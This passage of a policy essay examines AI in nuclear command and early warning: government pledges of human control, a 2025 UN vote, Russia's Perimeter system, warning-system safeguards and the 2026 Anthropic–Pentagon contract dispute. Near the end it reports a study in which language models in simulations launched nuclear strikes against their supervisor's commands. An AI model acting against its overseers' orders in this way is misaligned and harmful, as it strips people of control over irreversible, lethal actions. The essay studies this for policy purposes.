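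Congress has considered a stronger rule than the statement of policy it passed. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Auditors could have enforced a ban on spending, but there is little they can enforce in a statement of policy. The bill did not become law in that Congress.

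The US military's stated position is consistent with these texts. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that AI would improve the military's ability to make decisions but must never be allowed to make nuclear decisions. He wanted AI to help process the growing volume of data, a use that most of the commitments do not restrict.

### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed. Member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. They urged the nuclear powers to publish doctrines stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice.

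The vote on 1 December was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China did not vote against the resolution, but Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained.

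The United States, Britain and France opposed the nuclear AI resolution, which seems odd because it cites their own promises with approval. The most often quoted American objection was to a different text. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that US diplomats warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". They were explaining their vote against a broader resolution on military AI, which a UN committee approved by 166 votes to five. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate did not mention the nuclear AI resolution and referred listeners to a joint statement that France had delivered for the three allies on several nuclear texts.

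The wording suggests some reasons for their opposition. The resolution describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on nuclear deterrence do not accept as a guide to policy. It also applies to whole command systems, while the Biden and Xi sentence applies to one decision. Some governments may intend to keep their own promises but not want 118 others to define them.

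Countries without nuclear weapons had complaints too. Switzerland voted in favour, but its delegate said the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular, and could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of war. He also thought one paragraph confused the ordinary weaknesses of computers with those specific to AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but complained that the sponsors had weakened the text to win over nuclear powers, which rejected it anyway.

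Diplomacy in 2026 added little to these commitments. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so its members agreed no common text on AI or anything else. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants at a UN exchange on military AI in Geneva in June said that people must make nuclear decisions, but most of the discussion concerned conventional war.

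News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that in October India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". This is close to the Chinese and American sentence and has the same limits. In September, the United States and China agreed to a continuing dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help one government explain an accident to the other, but it doesn't restrict what either installs in its warning system.

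### Perimeter

Russia appears to have made no public promise comparable to those in the table. Its Perimeter system, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, is the closest known system to automatic nuclear retaliation. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on nuclear communications. The journalist David Hoffman interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

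According to Hoffman, Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. Perimeter instead passes launch authority to a bunker crew, and only after it has detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The crew would then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Perimeter responds to explosions rather than to warning of a launch, so sunlight on clouds or a false count on a warning screen would not set it off. Yarynich argued that this made a hasty war less likely, because leaders who doubted a missile warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that the country would still retaliate if they were killed. The argument is reasonable, though it would not apply to the imaginary system in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, which fired as soon as sensors detected NATO missiles or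 aircraft. But Perimeter would be most dangerous after a limited nuclear attack, when the leaders might be alive but unable to communicate.

Perimeter also shows that a promise of human control may guarantee little. Its crew must act before anything is launched, so Russia could sign Biden and Xi's statement on human control without changing the system. Yet the officers in the bunker would have no one to ask and almost no information except the system's own report that its conditions had been met.

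Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has not said how much of it is now automatic, whether the bunker crew remains, or whether engineers have added software that learns from data.

### What a promise of human control leaves open

A government could keep the promise Biden and Xi made, to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and still retaliate because of a program's error. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports a 95% chance that an attack is under way, when the true chance is 1%. An officer passes the figure to the president, who orders retaliation.

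The American, British and French commitments of 2022 go further because they include actions critical to "informing" a decision, which, read strictly, covers early warning. But none of the three governments has publicly defined which actions are critical, or what a person in the loop must be able to see. For example, if Northrop Grumman's filter removes a track from the screen, no person approves that rejection. If the track belonged to a real missile, rejecting it would affect what the president knew. Whether this would break the American commitment depends on whether rejecting one track among thousands counts as a critical action.

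The people behind the promise did not intend to keep AI out of warning systems. McGuire calls opposing all AI in nuclear command, control and communications "profoundly wrong" because AI will be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection, and says the restriction should apply to the decision to use the weapons. Agahi accepts many of the same benefits but warns that an AI assessment could influence leaders without accounting for important information or uncertainty. The two positions are compatible, but only Agahi gives a reason to regulate the software used before a decision to use the weapons.

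The boundary of nuclear software is also unclear. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting the command networks of all its forces includes nuclear command as a line of work. Through such connections, a summary written by a language model for a conventional campaign could reach a president considering a nuclear strike. A rule that covered only programs labelled "nuclear" would not cover this use. The commitments would also permit the automated workflows that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September, provided they stopped short of a nuclear decision.

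How urgent the need for better rules is depends on how quickly the military adopts AI for nuclear work. Scharre and Depp's view that nuclear uses are a low priority suggests there is still time to write them. But they told War on the Rocks that work has not stopped, and gave the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks as an example. Low priority could also mean that nobody senior pays attention while contractors add AI to one component after another. Scharre and Depp consider the Chinese and American statement a valuable first step, with much left to do.

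### Proposals for warning systems

One proposal is to require a check that does not use AI. A government could decide that no warning of attack reaches the president based on a trained model alone, and keep at least one data path, from sensor to screen, that runs on conventional software. This would preserve the independence that makes two agreeing sensors much more convincing than one. The objection is that conventional software also misses things, and a country might have to maintain a slower system alongside the new one. A check that relied on radar would also show nothing in the first minutes of an attack.

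Testing standards are hard to set because it takes so long to show that false alarms are rare. Operators would have to run a complete system for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it raises one on fewer than 1 day in 10,000. A realistic standard would therefore rely on recorded data the developers have never seen, on faults introduced on purpose, and on separate results for each type of missile, and someone other than the developer would have to run the tests. Auditors with security clearances can examine secret systems and publish only part of what they find, as GAO did with NORAD's computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The same approach would address the objection governments could raise that publishing the results would help an enemy.

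Countries could also share data on failures. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement could be extended to cover serious false warnings produced by software. In 2000 the United States and Russia went further and agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened.

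Secrecy limits what governments could share. If the United States told Russia which real missiles its filter had rejected, it would show Russia how to hide a launch. False alarms are safer to discuss. Knowing that sunlight once caused a satellite to give a false alarm is less useful to an attacker, though it might still suggest a way to create a distraction. A government could share the cause of a false alarm without the data, and others could still check whether their own systems had the same fault.

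More time to decide would help more than most improvements to the software. In the earlier illustration, radar confirmation raised the chance that an alarm was real from about 1% to about 99%. For the satellite alarm alone to reach 99%, a better classifier would have to cut false alarms by a factor of about 10,000. Waiting for radar confirmation would give a president the same confidence without a better classifier.

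The United States could create that time by giving up the option of launching its land-based missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them, and relying on its submarines to retaliate. Since 1998, India has proposed a related step at the UN, asking nuclear powers to take their weapons off high alert. Critics reply that a country might lose most of its land-based missiles by waiting, and that in a crisis the first country to put its weapons back on alert would appear to be preparing an attack. The second point is a serious objection to taking missiles off alert, but a much weaker one to keeping them ready and not firing them on warning alone.

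Some functions may be dangerous enough to ban altogether, most obviously a program's ability to order a launch. Other candidates include programs that raise the alert level of nuclear forces or send a warning to the president with no officer involved. Software that is supposed to wait for orders may act without them. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 language models in simulations and found cases in which a model carried out a nuclear strike in violation of its supervisor's commands. A ban would be more dependable if the final step required a physical action, such as turning a key that software cannot operate.

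A rival would struggle to verify any such ban. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads, which differed between the two missiles. No equivalent test exists for a trained model. Researchers can't yet interpret a neural network's internal numbers well enough to agree on what it will do, and a government could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. Governments would also be reluctant to allow inspections that could reveal a warning system's weaknesses, which are among their most valuable secrets.

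This objection is much stronger against bans than against the other proposals. A country that keeps an independent check, tests its software properly or gives its president more time becomes less likely to start a war by mistake even if its rival does none of these things, so it does not need to inspect the rival first. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control in the strict sense, but they see a place for confidence-building measures, in which governments explain what they are doing without accepting limits.

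### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, argued about whether a company could set limits on how the government used its AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to operate on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company's terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

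The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a hypothetical question about a nuclear attack had made the dispute worse. According to a defence official, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered, according to the official, that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

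Amodei argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that his two exceptions had not, as far as he knew, obstructed any military operation. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that the law and elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces operate. The two sides therefore disagreed much less about what the military should do with Claude than about who had the right to decide.

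Neither gave way by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label designed for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and American forces used Claude in it through Maven.

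OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, and published contract language under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI presented this as protection equal to or better than Anthropic's. Unlike Anthropic's terms, however, this clause sets a limit that the department can change by changing its own policy.

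Anthropic sued in March, in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, and found that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, giving weight to the government's control over military purchases during a war. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and neither finally decided whether the designations were lawful.

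### Depending on a supplier, or on the buyer

There is no public evidence that Claude is part of the missile warning system. A language model would be a poor choice for guiding an interceptor, but it could plausibly summarise sensor reports or list the available responses. Permission that depended on a telephone call would be useless in that role, because Blair's timetable gives the president about seven minutes to deliberate and a five-minute call to a company would take most of that time. Whatever Amodei said, the two sides would have to settle every permitted use in advance.

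A supplier could also affect a warning through how it trains and updates the model. A model trained to avoid helping with violence might refuse to assess a nuclear attack even if the contract allowed it, and a new version might answer differently from the one officers had tested. In court, the government raised the possibility that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company replied that it did not have the access to do so once the military was running the model on its own systems.

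If Anthropic is right, most of this danger has a technical remedy. The military could keep a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and test it on the exact questions it would face, including those it might refuse. It could then accept a new version only after repeating the tests. This would delay improvements, as testing does for any other part of a warning system.

The buyer can also interrupt the supply. If Claude had been an essential part of missile warning in February 2026, Trump's order would have given the Pentagon six months to replace a component that might have taken years to test. A warning system should therefore keep working if any company withdraws its model or the government bans it.

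The Pentagon has a good argument that private executives should not control national defence. Nobody elected them, they can change their terms, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose which wars its missiles could be used in. But a supplier knows things about its product that the buyer may not. A supplier's statement that a model is too unreliable for a task is more like an engineer's warning than a political veto. The buyer has reason to want such warnings early, and a company that expects to be punished for them may stop giving them.

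Without a supplier's limits, the public depends on the restraint of the government that uses the model. Under "any lawful use", the only limits are those in law, and the law contains very few on nuclear warning. The Nuclear Posture Review is policy, the Biden and Xi sentence is a pair of statements, and the 2025 authorisation act attaches no penalty to its principle. A supplier that refuses the terms can't limit the government for long, since another company may accept them the same evening, as OpenAI did. Congress could set limits by forbidding the military to spend money on functions that Congress considers too dangerous, and this law would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.
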